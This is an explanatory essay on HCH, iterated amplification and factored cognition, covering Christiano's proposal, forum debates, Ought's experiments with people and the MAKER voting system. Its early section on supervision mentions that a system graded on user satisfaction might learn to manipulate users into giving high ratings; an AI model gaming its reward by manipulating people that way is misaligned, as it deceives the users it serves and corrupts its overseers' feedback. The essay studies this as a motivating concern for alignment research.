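# Can many short-lived reasoners together do long-horizon thinking? HCH and factored cognition

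## HCH, amplification and the case that they can scale

HCH is an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of that same person, each of whom can consult further copies. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that contains itself. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, described it in a short post, *Humans Consulting HCH*, in January 2016 and republished the post on the forum LessWrong in 2018. Nobody can build HCH, since it would require an unlimited supply of perfect copies. It matters because iterated amplification, a training method, aims to produce AI systems whose answers approximate those HCH would give.

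HCH and amplification both address a problem of supervision. People train a machine-learning system by showing it good answers or grading its answers, which works as long as a person can do the task or judge it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks "beyond human scale" that no single person can do or judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A system would learn very slowly if it had to wait years to see how a policy turned out, and grading it on a short-term stand-in such as user satisfaction risks teaching it to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano's alternative is to assemble the supervision from many small pieces of human judgment.

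Whether many short-lived reasoners can together do what takes one mind years is a question about capability. Answering it doesn't settle whether the collective might come to pursue something that none of its members wants, or vice versa.

### One question, down the tree and back

Christiano's definition starts with a person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult other copies, and so on, forming a tree with Hugh at the top. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, observed that this is a family of schemes that differ in which human is used and how long each copy gets to think. Time a copy spends waiting for answers from the copies below it doesn't count.

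Another commenter, Vaniver, followed a mathematical conjecture through the tree. Hugh cannot prove the conjecture, but he sees how he could prove it from three smaller results, lemmas A, B and C, so he sends each to a separate copy. The copy who receives A is stuck too, but could prove it from Aa, Ab and Ac, and sends those out. The copy who receives Aa finds it easy and returns a proof, without needing to know about the original conjecture. The copy working on A then reads which lemmas were proved, disproved or left undecided, and either writes a verdict on A or sends out new questions. The verdict goes up to Hugh, who does the same with A, B and C.

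Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh responds to a question by handing it to the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, and nobody will do any work. Vaniver agreed that this policy leads to infinite recursion. The recursion ends if Hugh answers whatever he can himself and divides only the rest, and if every question he passes down meets Kennaway's condition of being smaller than the one he received, in an ordering that rules out endless descent. To handle circular dependencies (A depends on B, B on C, C on A), Hugh can attach to each question a record of the questions above it, and a copy who gets nowhere can report that. Without such rules, the definition may not specify a single HCH, as Christiano conceded.

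Kennaway also doubted that there was anything to gain, arguing that the exercise is pointless unless the machine simulates Hugh faster than Hugh thinks, and that even then Hugh only gets sooner an answer he would have reached alone. But that is close to what proponents want, because Hugh would otherwise never get an answer that takes him ten thousand years to reach. Kennaway's argument does omit that a single Hugh who thought for ten thousand years would remember at least some of it, while each copy in the tree starts fresh.

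### Strong HCH

In the conjecture example, messages travel only up and down the tree, mostly when a copy starts or finishes. Vaniver noted that separate branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. A more serious limit is that each copy has to fit what it finds into an answer that the copy above can read and use in the short time it has.

Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, also describes strong HCH. In this version, the copies can message each other directly and read and write to a shared external memory, so they could carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can. Zhu called the plain tree "weak HCH" and added that most people meant the weak version by "HCH", while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

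The main device is the pointer, a short label that stands for something too long to copy into a message. Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) gives the example of a copy that has had an insight and shared it with a second copy, which can pass it on to a third by pointing to the first. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the nonprofit Ought, which had Christiano on its board, describes how repeated exchanges would work. Creating an agent returns a pointer, @1, to an agent who has not yet heard anything. Sending a message to @1 returns a reply and a new pointer, @2, to that agent as it is after the exchange. The asker can follow up with @2, who remembers the conversation, or try a different question on @1, who does not. Messages can also contain pointers, so someone else can question @2 as well. Ought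 acknowledged that live people do not work like this, since nobody can return a person to their state before a conversation.

A subquestion thus becomes more like a correspondence. A copy who doubts one step in the proof of lemma A can ask whoever wrote it, without reading the rest. Zhu thought the difference between weak and strong HCH might determine whether HCH can accumulate knowledge. If Hugh doesn't know calculus, his weak HCH would struggle to design a rocket. In strong HCH, the calculus could build up in the shared memory as people worked on it, rather like ants in a colony, though Zhu admitted being confused about how this would work in detail.

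### Amplification and distillation

Running an actual tree would be impractical, because if every copy asks ten questions, each further level takes ten times as much work. Iterated amplification therefore builds only one level at a time and uses a trained model in place of all the levels below it.

Christiano and colleagues wrote H for the human expert, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the group that H forms with several copies of X. In amplification, H takes a question Q, thinks of a useful subquestion Q₁ and gets X's answer A₁. H uses A₁ to choose Q₂, continues for a fixed number of rounds, and then writes the final answer A. Distillation is ordinary training on the resulting pairs of Q and A, until X alone can produce in one step roughly what the group produced in many. Copies of the improved X then replace the old ones in the group, and the cycle repeats. To reduce the expert's work,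 the researchers also trained a second model, H′, to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and used it to generate most of the training data.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no help and can answer only the easy questions. X learns to answer those. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer these too, so H and X together stay slightly more capable than X alone. Hubinger (2020) explained in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a model that imitates the group becomes HCH in the limit, but reaching the limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Short of that limit, each distillation loses some of the group's ability. In Nguyen's account, amplification adds a to the system's ability and distillation takes away d, so a cycle is worth running only if a is larger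 than d. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that taught itself without human games, improved by the same alternation, with search through possible moves as the amplifier. Unlike Go, where each game has a winner, this process has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer comes from how H divides questions and combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues used decomposition only to generate training data. The finished model, X, is not itself a tree and may solve the problem in a quite different, more holistic way. Decomposition can therefore be a good way to produce training examples even if it is a wasteful way to solve the problem.

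Christiano had already sketched versions of HCH that could be built in the original post. With a prediction algorithm P, HCH^P is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P. With a reinforcement learner A, max-HCH^A is A's output when it optimizes for the rating of a human who can consult max-HCH^A. A third version replaces P with a prediction market. None of them can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano guessed that max-HCH^A could probably use its learner's full ability and that the other two probably could not. He also expected that a more guarded human would get a less capable system, but one more likely to reflect that human's interests.

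The 2018 paper tested the loop on five small algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model sees a fixed shuffle σ of 64 items and has to work out where item x ends up after k rounds of it. The decomposition halves the problem: σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)), with one extra application of σ when the number of rounds is odd. Only the question of where an item goes in a single round gets a guaranteed correct answer. The other puzzles were

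- evaluating a variable at the end of a chain of assignments,
- summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern,
- finding the distance between two points in a network,
- finding which labelled point a given point connects to.

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than a model trained on the true answers, and used about twice the computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it. Errors accumulated with depth. The group was slightly less accurate at each level than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one.

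The results are weak evidence about human thought because H was a program, with decompositions the researchers had written by hand. The researchers said explicitly that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They did show that the loop is stable when good decompositions are available, which was not obvious because the model's learning target changes as the model improves.

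### Why the pieces are short

X learns from examples, so people have to produce many of them. Suppose a project needs 24,000 samples of a human at work, the largest number in the 2018 experiments. If each sample takes ten minutes, a hundred people could produce them all in a week, working 4,000 hours in total. One-day samples would take the same people about a working year. Ten-year samples would take 240,000 person-years, and the first would not arrive for a decade. Realistic tasks would need far more samples than the puzzles did. Christiano and colleagues met the same obstacle with outcomes in their example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model could learn to predict a system's long-term health, but only from data that arrive after a ten-year delay.

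If each piece of reasoning has to be short, long-horizon ability must come from how the pieces fit together. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses that name for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The factored cognition hypothesis is the strong claim that any task can be split, and its parts split again, until one person can do each piece in a short time. The hypothesis is only about capability, so whether a tree's answers are harmful has no bearing on whether it is true. Hubinger thinks the usefulness of imitative amplification depends on this hypothesis. The method should be strong enough if people can always break a task they cannot do into easier ones, but it will fall short if hard problems take flashes of insight that trees of people cannot reproduce. The hypothesis only has to hold for the sort of people who would supply the training data, with whatever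 training they get, so it does not matter if a random passer-by could not do the work.

### Christiano's case, and a tree of ten levels

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues argued that the group only has to beat a single copy of X. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. Coordinating copies should also be easier than coordinating people in an office, because copies can work one after another on problems that are hard to work on in parallel, and they have no careers or factions. Human organisations outperform individuals even with those handicaps. In the transit example, H asks for comparisons of usefulness and cost and for a search for risks. The question about cost leads to questions about construction, and then about similar projects elsewhere and how this one differs from them. These points make it plausible that the loop gets started, but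 a series of small gains can level off well below the work of a good expert.

Christiano's case that HCH can reach difficult insights relies on universality. As Zhu explained this view, every difficult insight is a chain of smaller, easier ones, and a universal reasoner can get to the end of any such chain with enough time. Christiano thought that most humans above some threshold of intelligence are universal in this sense, and that chimpanzees are not. Zhu illustrated the idea with Fermat's last theorem. The example assumes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years. It also assumes that someone with an IQ of 160 can do in a hundred years what the first person does in one, and likewise for 140 against 160 and 120 against 140. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. That is impractical, but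 the argument is about what the process can eventually reach, and speed is left to distillation. In HCH, one copy makes some progress, writes it down and passes it to a fresh copy, who makes some more. If this works, the tree comes to resemble one person thinking for a very long time, which Zhu thought HCH was trying to capture.

Zhu assumed the exchange rates, which nobody has measured. The person in the example reflects without a break, whereas someone in the tree stops after ten minutes or a day and has to write down everything the next person needs. Some skills are also hard to break into parts. Zhu recalled Christiano allowing that for a task like translation, where people have little explicit knowledge of what they are doing, the tree might have to rely on brute statistical regularities that nobody can break down further.

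A commenter on the HCH post, cousin_it, asked what the hardest problem is that HCH could solve with ten levels, if each person had one day to think and could put ten queries to the next level. The tree would hold 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, who would do about 1.11 billion person-days of work, or some three million person-years.

How much of that work can build on earlier work depends on the order of the queries. If everyone sends all ten queries at once, a chain of dependent thought runs from the top level to the bottom and back, using at most one day from each level, so no chain exceeds ten days however many people are working. If everyone instead waits for each answer before writing the next query, each subtree can build on the one before it, and in principle the chain can run through all 1.11 billion days. But everything one subtree hands to the next passes through the person above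 them, who has one day to read ten answers and write ten questions. Pointers would help a good deal, because that person could pass along a body of work without reading it.

Christiano guessed that a tree of this size was "in the ballpark of" getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers. He added that it depended on the human, that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it was one of them. One day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and nine in ten people in this tree are on the bottom level, with one day each and nobody to ask. Cousin_it asked Christiano how he had arrived at the guess and what a typical day would look like for people at the various levels, but the thread contains no answer.

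## What Ought found when people worked in small, separate pieces

Between autumn 2018 and January 2020, Ought gave people small pieces of larger tasks, limited how long they could work or how much they could read, and checked whether their combined work produced an answer. Most participants had minutes or less, compared with a day for each person in cousin_it's tree, and one capable person could have finished almost any of the tasks alone in under two hours. The experiments therefore test whether a fairly ordinary task still gets done after it is divided among people. The case for HCH needs this to be true first, but the experiments don't directly test tasks that would take one person years of study.

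As of July 2018, Ought had tried breaking questions into parts only informally, with one person doing all the work. Someone working this way still remembers the original question while working on a part of it. The next step was to give the parts to different people.

### Mosaic: ninety seconds per question

Ought built a web app called Mosaic for this kind of work. It shows each participant one workspace at a time, with a question, space to write an answer, and the option to send out subquestions. Each workspace has a time budget. A participant who can't answer within that budget can give part of it to a subquestion, which becomes a new workspace for someone else. Mosaic controls which workspace each participant sees, and holds a question back until its subquestions have answers.

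In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions in Mosaic, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. All but one used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and all but the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace. The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, including time spent discussing strategy.

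Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, at least six times as long. If those hours are elapsed time, with seven or more people working at once, the increase in total working time was much larger. Participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

Some of the trouble came from the setup. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought became more hopeful about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Participants also had no settled norms about whether to use all their allotted time or return what they couldn't use well. To save time, Ought added "oracles", people with unlimited time and full background knowledge who answer the subquestions that seem least informative, so everyone else can work on the interesting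 ones. This makes experiments practical, but it means that some of the work in a tree with oracles isn't done in short pieces. The tree's success would partly depend on whether the experimenters were right about which pieces were easy.

The slowness does not come from a limit on what a tree can compute. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a command-line system for the same kind of question-answering and used it to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The software stored the steps and could then evaluate every later expression by itself. But those steps are fixed rules for rewriting symbols, and nobody has such rules for working out what an SAT passage implies.

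Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions, but said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expected participants to learn to solve the SAT questions reliably, and suspected that the sessions had not reached the core difficulty of the problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder, later explained that the experiments so far had been meant to get feedback on the setup, "not to gather object-level data", and that the design had changed a lot from week to week.

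### Relay: ten minutes, then a stranger takes over

In Ought's Relay experiment, people worked in a chain instead of a tree. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of math problems solved by writing code. The first player got the problem, a document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, the notes and code went to a second player who had seen none of the work, and so on until someone found the right answer, which the Project Euler site could check. Every player could see the whole problem, but one who needed eight minutes to understand it had only two left to make progress. Most players therefore depended on someone earlier in the chain to leave them a manageable task.

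The players put in 48 hours of work on 40 problems and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Many of the failures may therefore be problems that got less work than a single programmer would have given them.

That excuse does not apply to the longest chain, in which forty-one players spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. The task was to count the numbers below a certain size that use all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The code used a row of true-or-false values to record which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly set the value for the number's first digit to false. The players made substantial progress, but the faulty line was still there when the last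 of them stopped, and it probably contributed to the failure. It was hard to learn how the program worked and also find the faulty line in ten minutes. Ought also noted that players could not be confident in code written by strangers, some of whom had introduced bugs.

Chains went better when somebody left a self-contained next step. One player recalled a problem about primes where the next step in the notes was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which could be done in one turn without understanding the rest of the problem. The same player also opened ten-page documents that took their whole ten-minute turn to read. In response, some players used their turns to help the next person by restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for parts of the code or keeping a list of tasks.

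Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and his colleagues drew no firm conclusion about factored cognition. Most players worked on only a few problems, but it took several attempts to learn that leaving the work in good order matters more than making as much progress as possible. Skill varied widely, and some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it is hard to blame a failure on the division of labour. No one ran a controlled comparison between relays and individuals. The team said only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on Project Euler problems than one person working in the usual way. Ought decided not to continue the project.

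### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. In factored generation, which Mosaic's first experiments used, participants divided up the work of producing an answer. In factored evaluation, they divide up the work of judging answers that somebody else has produced. If the task is to list the nouns in a sentence, participants in the evaluation version decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

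Ought gave four reasons for the switch. If experts, including trained AI systems, can already produce good answers, there is no point in reproducing their ability through decomposition. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation needed extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity. Ought could shrink them by letting oracles handle whole branches and having an adversary choose which branches to open up, but this brought the experiment close to factored evaluation anyway. Finally, if a model can't imitate a demonstration exactly, the demonstration doesn't provide a way to compare the model's imperfect attempts. An evaluation does, so it can serve as a reward. Stuhlmüller compared the change to replacing imitation with reinforcement learning in the distillation step of amplification.

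The switch also changed what a success would show. In factored generation, the people working on short pieces have to solve the problem together. In factored evaluation, an expert solves it, perhaps after long study, and the people working on short pieces only have to recognise a good answer. Success at evaluation would be encouraging for supervising capable AI systems, but it would be weaker evidence that many thinkers working briefly can replace one who studies a subject for years.

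In the new game, a judge faces a question such as what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thinks of an album. The judge can read at most 650 characters, a little over a hundred words, and so never sees the whole review. Two experts who can read all of it offer different answers. One is honest, and the other tries to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. The judge can ask them up to six questions before choosing. Neither expert can misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appears, so quotations are the only evidence the judge can rely on.

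The game is recursive. If the judge asks, for example, whether the reviewer likes the singing, the experts again give two answers. A different judge, with the same limits and the same right to ask questions, has to work out which is honest. The process ends only when judges decide without asking anything.

By October 2019 more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. The trees again grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months, and the judge at the top still had not chosen an answer. To fix this, Ought used a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on one path through the tree and concede everything else. With six questions per judge, a tree with three levels of questions can hold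 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 questions, while a single path has three.

Ought had hoped that competition would produce good strategies, as it does in other games. Instead, it mostly produced tricks specific to the rules and to Pitchfork reviews. Even well-trained people misread questions and texts, so a dishonest expert could win because a judge made a mistake. Ought began giving the same piece to several people and letting them vote. It also decided that its own staff should design the strategies and test them on much shallower trees. One suggestion from the game was to have the experts write out a complete argument in advance, in a standard format, and then check it. The last experiment took much the same form.

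### Arguments about film reviews

In January 2020 Ought reported on 51 arguments about 51 film reviews from Roger Ebert's website. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, choosing one they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, whether or not it was true. At depth 0 the tree is just the claim. At depth 1 it adds quotations from the review as evidence, and at depth 2 it puts subclaims between the claim and the quotations. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

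Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others assumed that all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true. In the depth-2 trees that Ought analysed, at least four people judged each step. Ought called a step valid if the estimate at a chosen percentile exceeded a chosen threshold, and counted the whole tree as true only if every step was valid.

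The strict rule makes sense if accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, but it makes reliability harder to maintain as trees grow. If judges correctly accepted each sound step 90% of the time, independently, a true claim with four steps, about the average at depth 2, would pass 66% of the time. A true claim with twenty steps would pass 12% of the time.

| Depth | Trees | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
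|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 51 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 49 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. It chose them to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of acceptances correct. At depth 0 the judges had no evidence, and when they had to guess they were right on only 20 of the 51 claims, yet the fitted settings still give an accuracy of 0.55. Rejecting every claim would give 0.51. At depth 2, three other settings that Ought listed for comparison gave accuracies between 0.55 and 0.67. The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile of the estimates, which comes close to letting the most sceptical judge decide each step. Such a strict setting was needed because judges varied enormously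 on the same step and on average leaned towards believing claims, even false ones.

Evidence helped: judges with quotations beat the depth-0 baseline across a range of settings. It is less clear that depth helped. Judges gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2, and Ought said its results don't show whether the two differ significantly. Judges of the main claim could also read up to 600 characters at depth 2, compared with 400 at depth 1. The case for trees depends on depth, because short pieces of work can't add up to long work unless extra levels let the group handle something new.

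One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists rich kids who were angry at their parents and said the film becomes one about "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these lines could reasonably think the activists were teenagers. The reviewer meant adults who behave like children, which was clear from remarks throughout the full review, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college. But the second expert could quote only about 200 characters in rebuttal, and no passage that short corrected the impression. According to Ought, a claim like this looks more than 60% likely given the quotation alone but less than 10% likely given the full text, because the relevant context may be spread over some 5,000 characters.

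Part of that failure comes from the rules of the experiment. If the second expert could have written "these characters are too old for high school" and supported it with its own quotations, a judge might have caught the error, and Ought proposed allowing this. It looks harder to handle a review on Ebert's site that conveys that a film is good through a paragraph about its heroine's bad day, in which no single sentence praises anything. Ought expected larger trees to deal with such passages but had not tried them. In a larger tree, someone would have to describe the paragraph's overall effect, and a judge who had not read the paragraph would have to decide whether to believe the description.

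Ought examined the mistakes made at intermediate settings, where nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. In eight of the nine, judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. In eight of the twelve, mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially. These experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. Each wrote both the claim and its tree, and chose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. The results may not hold for claims that someone else chooses, particularly if those claims need longer chains of inference.

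### Ought's change of direction

The 2020 report described future work with trees of depth 5 and claims about whole collections of books, but neither followed. In Ought's list of posts, the next entry announces $3.8 million in donations, and the later ones are about forecasting and Elicit, a software tool. Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, announced the film-review results. In a comment on that post, the researcher Wei Dai later asked whether this was Ought's last word on factored cognition and what had happened, since the results did not seem very conclusive.

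Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) introduced Elicit, a tool to help people make and share predictions. The paper described factored cognition and factored evaluation as "yet unproven approaches" that AI would probably need to exceed human performance at such work, and said that human labour was too expensive to make good reasoning abundant. That cost explains the turn towards automation, but it doesn't show that decomposition fails.

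Ought had been automating the work on a small scale since 2019, when it trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to split up questions. For instance, the number of cells in a frog becomes the volume of the frog divided by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched human ones 15% of the time on estimates like this, and a system built on it correctly answered about 30% of a set of complex factual questions. As models improved, Elicit became a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. Stuhlmüller called it "the natural continuation" of the experiments with people.

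Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) still described reducing long-horizon tasks to meaningful short ones as the fundamental problem to solve. That August, someone asked whether anyone apart from Elicit was still researching factored cognition. Jungwon Byun (jungofthewon), Ought's chief operating officer, replied "not sure". Stuhlmüller named a few people at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in working on it.

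The work continued with language models in place of people. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues started with a simple way of splitting a task, ran it on examples with known answers, found the step that had gone wrong and improved it, often by splitting it further. For example, to find out what placebo a medical trial used, a program might first look for the relevant section of the paper and then extract the answer. If that fails, it can list the experiments in the paper and ask about each one. On test papers, accuracy on this task was 65%, up from 25% with a less divided method. Accuracy also rose from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had stuck to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing papers.

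These gains are much clearer than any Ought got from people, and they came on tasks its users actually had. But most of the decompositions were designed by a human developer who could consult the correct answers, and they helped mainly by getting the model to make better use of a long text. The developer could also study the whole task for as long as necessary, which nobody inside an HCH tree can do.

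## Whether a tree can match one mind that studies for years

The debate about HCH is mainly about problems that one person could solve only after years of study. Ought's experiments did not include problems that hard, so people on both sides have argued instead from test cases, the record of human organisations and, since 2025, language models that hand work to copies of themselves.

### Inventing what takes longer than a day to learn

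In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Christiano how a tree of people who each live for only one day would invent Hessian-free optimization. In his example, the people are smart but start out knowing only arithmetic, and they can get as far as algebra by the end of the day.

Hessian-free optimization is a technique for training neural networks. Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, and it helps to know both the slope of the error and how that slope changes as the weights change. The Hessian is the table of these changes, which are second derivatives. For a network with a million weights, the table has a trillion entries, and the technique gets much of the benefit without writing it out. Yudkowsky chose the technique because it has no everyday metaphor. A teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration,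 but Yudkowsky doubted that anything similar would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. Even if such a metaphor existed, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

The members could run any program, including a general AI that understands calculus, by following simple rules for moving symbols around. Yudkowsky ruled out this answer in advance, comparing each member to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. His main reason was about goals, since the members' good intentions would have no influence on what the program did. But this approach also helps less with capability than it seems to, because somebody has to write the program, and people who stop at algebra are in no position to do so.

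Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long, but he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. He wrote that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. Inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so they would need simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions. He thought the approach could manage things that seemed to him even harder than Hessian-free optimization, but he did not describe how the one-day members would do this.

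Yudkowsky had no objection to groups as such, and thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. Human mathematicians also die with their subject unfinished, but each has years to learn what the earlier ones found. Christiano argues for universality on the grounds that any hard insight breaks down into a chain of easier ones. It doesn't follow that a person can learn in one day everything they need to add the next link, and this is the real difficulty, rather than the length of the chain. A large enough tree will reach the hard insight if good notes always make that possible, but more members won't help if some links take a year of preparation. The "flashes of insight" that Hubinger worried about may be such links, since they tend to come to people who already know a great deal of the material.

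Rafael Harth, in a series of posts on factored cognition, observes that a person thinking alone also breaks problems into smaller ones, which at first seems to favour the tree. Most people asked to multiply 12 by 17 in their heads, for example, work out 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, and add. A lone thinker stuck on a hard problem does the same, so decomposition can't be what separates the lone thinker from HCH.

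Harth still concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent. Someone who thinks for a hundred years can alternate between posing and answering questions millions of times, with each answer improving the next question, while someone with an hour can do this only a few times. The person with an hour also has to learn from the rest of the tree through text, which is a poor way to acquire any skill that takes many examples.

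Harth's simple model of the first problem assumes that each answered question adds a fraction c to the thinker's current progress, so progress grows as (1 + c)^t after t questions. If each answer from a subtree doubles a member's progress, ten questions multiply it by about 1,000. If the lone thinker spends only seconds on each question and each answer adds just a thousandth to their progress, they need about 7,000 questions to match the member. After 20,000 questions, their progress is nearly half a million times the member's.

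The model assumes that members can't pass on their understanding. If each copy could write down what it understood well enough for the next to start from the same point, t would keep growing from copy to copy and the lone thinker would have no special advantage. Harth's case therefore depends mostly on the second problem, which is how much understanding can be conveyed in text. A member could also ask the tree which question to ask next, but Harth thought that finding the perfect question is about as hard as solving the problem.

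Harth put the probability at 85% that Ought would not demonstrate people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if each person had 30 minutes, no previous knowledge of the subject, and the use of pointers, as in strong HCH. Before writing the series, Harth would have said 50 to 60%. Ought ended its experiments with people without attempting such a demonstration.

### What human organisations show

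John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a deliberately one-sided 2022 post that most hard problems don't split well. He pointed to ordinary institutions, which have strong incentives to divide work efficiently and plenty of practice, but still run into coordination problems. He expected the same problems in an HCH tree because its members are humans or imitations of humans.

Wentworth accepted that some work divides very well, as it does on production lines and in any competitive market with interchangeable products. He was also more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But a tree for alignment research has to split every subproblem, then every part of those, and a single part that people can't split is enough to spoil the result. An engineer who replied to the post blamed "leaky abstractions". An abstraction lets someone use a component without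 knowing how it works, and it leaks when a detail it leaves out turns out to matter. Ought's judges had this problem with the film reviews, where a few quotations stood in for the whole text.

Wei Dai objected that HCH differs from a company in two ways that might be crucial. Its members share goals, and it has practically unlimited free labour to spend on coordination. Economists' explanations of why firms exist and where markets waste resources depend on people having different interests. Dai argued that if everyone wanted the same thing, most of those inefficiencies would disappear from the models.

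Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same economics. Groups have to work out which contributions led to a good or bad result, and this is difficult even when nobody is trying to take undeserved credit. The startups he had worked at, with about 20 people, mostly had shared aims but still had many coordination problems. Prices also carry information that people with a common goal would still need. Another commenter described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that a resident took on. The residents already trusted each other to be honest, but the charge still saved them a great deal of negotiation.

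Dai answered that labour-intensive work is not necessarily a problem for a tree with free labour, and asked why shared goals and free labour together wouldn't be enough. Wentworth's best evidence was that most institutions don't spend the largest part of their budgets on coordinators. He would expect them to if adding coordinators kept helping. Another commenter proposed that HCH devote 90 or 99% of its work to organising itself. Wentworth replied that HCH would have to invent the methods for this, which looked to him about as hard as the alignment problem.

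Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, added that every copy can use the same protocol. A company has to train each new employee, but once someone finds a better way to hand over unfinished work in HCH, it improves the whole tree at once. HCH is also far larger than any company. Shah had predicted that Relay would go badly, so its results gave him little reason to change his mind about decomposition in general.

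These differences make organisations a poor guide to how well a tree would work. But organisations also have an advantage over a tree, since their employees stay for years, learn the business and remember why the last attempt failed. Wentworth's startups had coordination problems despite that advantage. Dai was defending HCH against one argument and remained fairly sceptical of HCH overall.

### A million steps without an error

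If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a hundred steps in a row all succeed only about 37% of the time, and a million almost never do. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system of very short-lived reasoners that overcame this problem and solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution alone began to fail at around six disks.

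In MAKER, each call to a language model makes one move. The model receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns its move and the new position. The software asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it leads every other by k votes, with k set to 3. It throws away any response that is too long or wrongly formatted, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning.

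Let p be the chance that one vote is correct. If there is only one wrong answer to compete with and the votes are independent, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, a million steps all succeed about 36% of the time when k is 3 and 99% of the time when k is 4. The margin k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task takes little more computation per step. The formula also implies that short pieces take less computation, because two votes count as agreeing only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do. If each call had to produce 100 moves, the expected computation for the whole task would rise by a factor of about 2.7. If each had to produce 1,000, it would rise by a factor of about 23,000.

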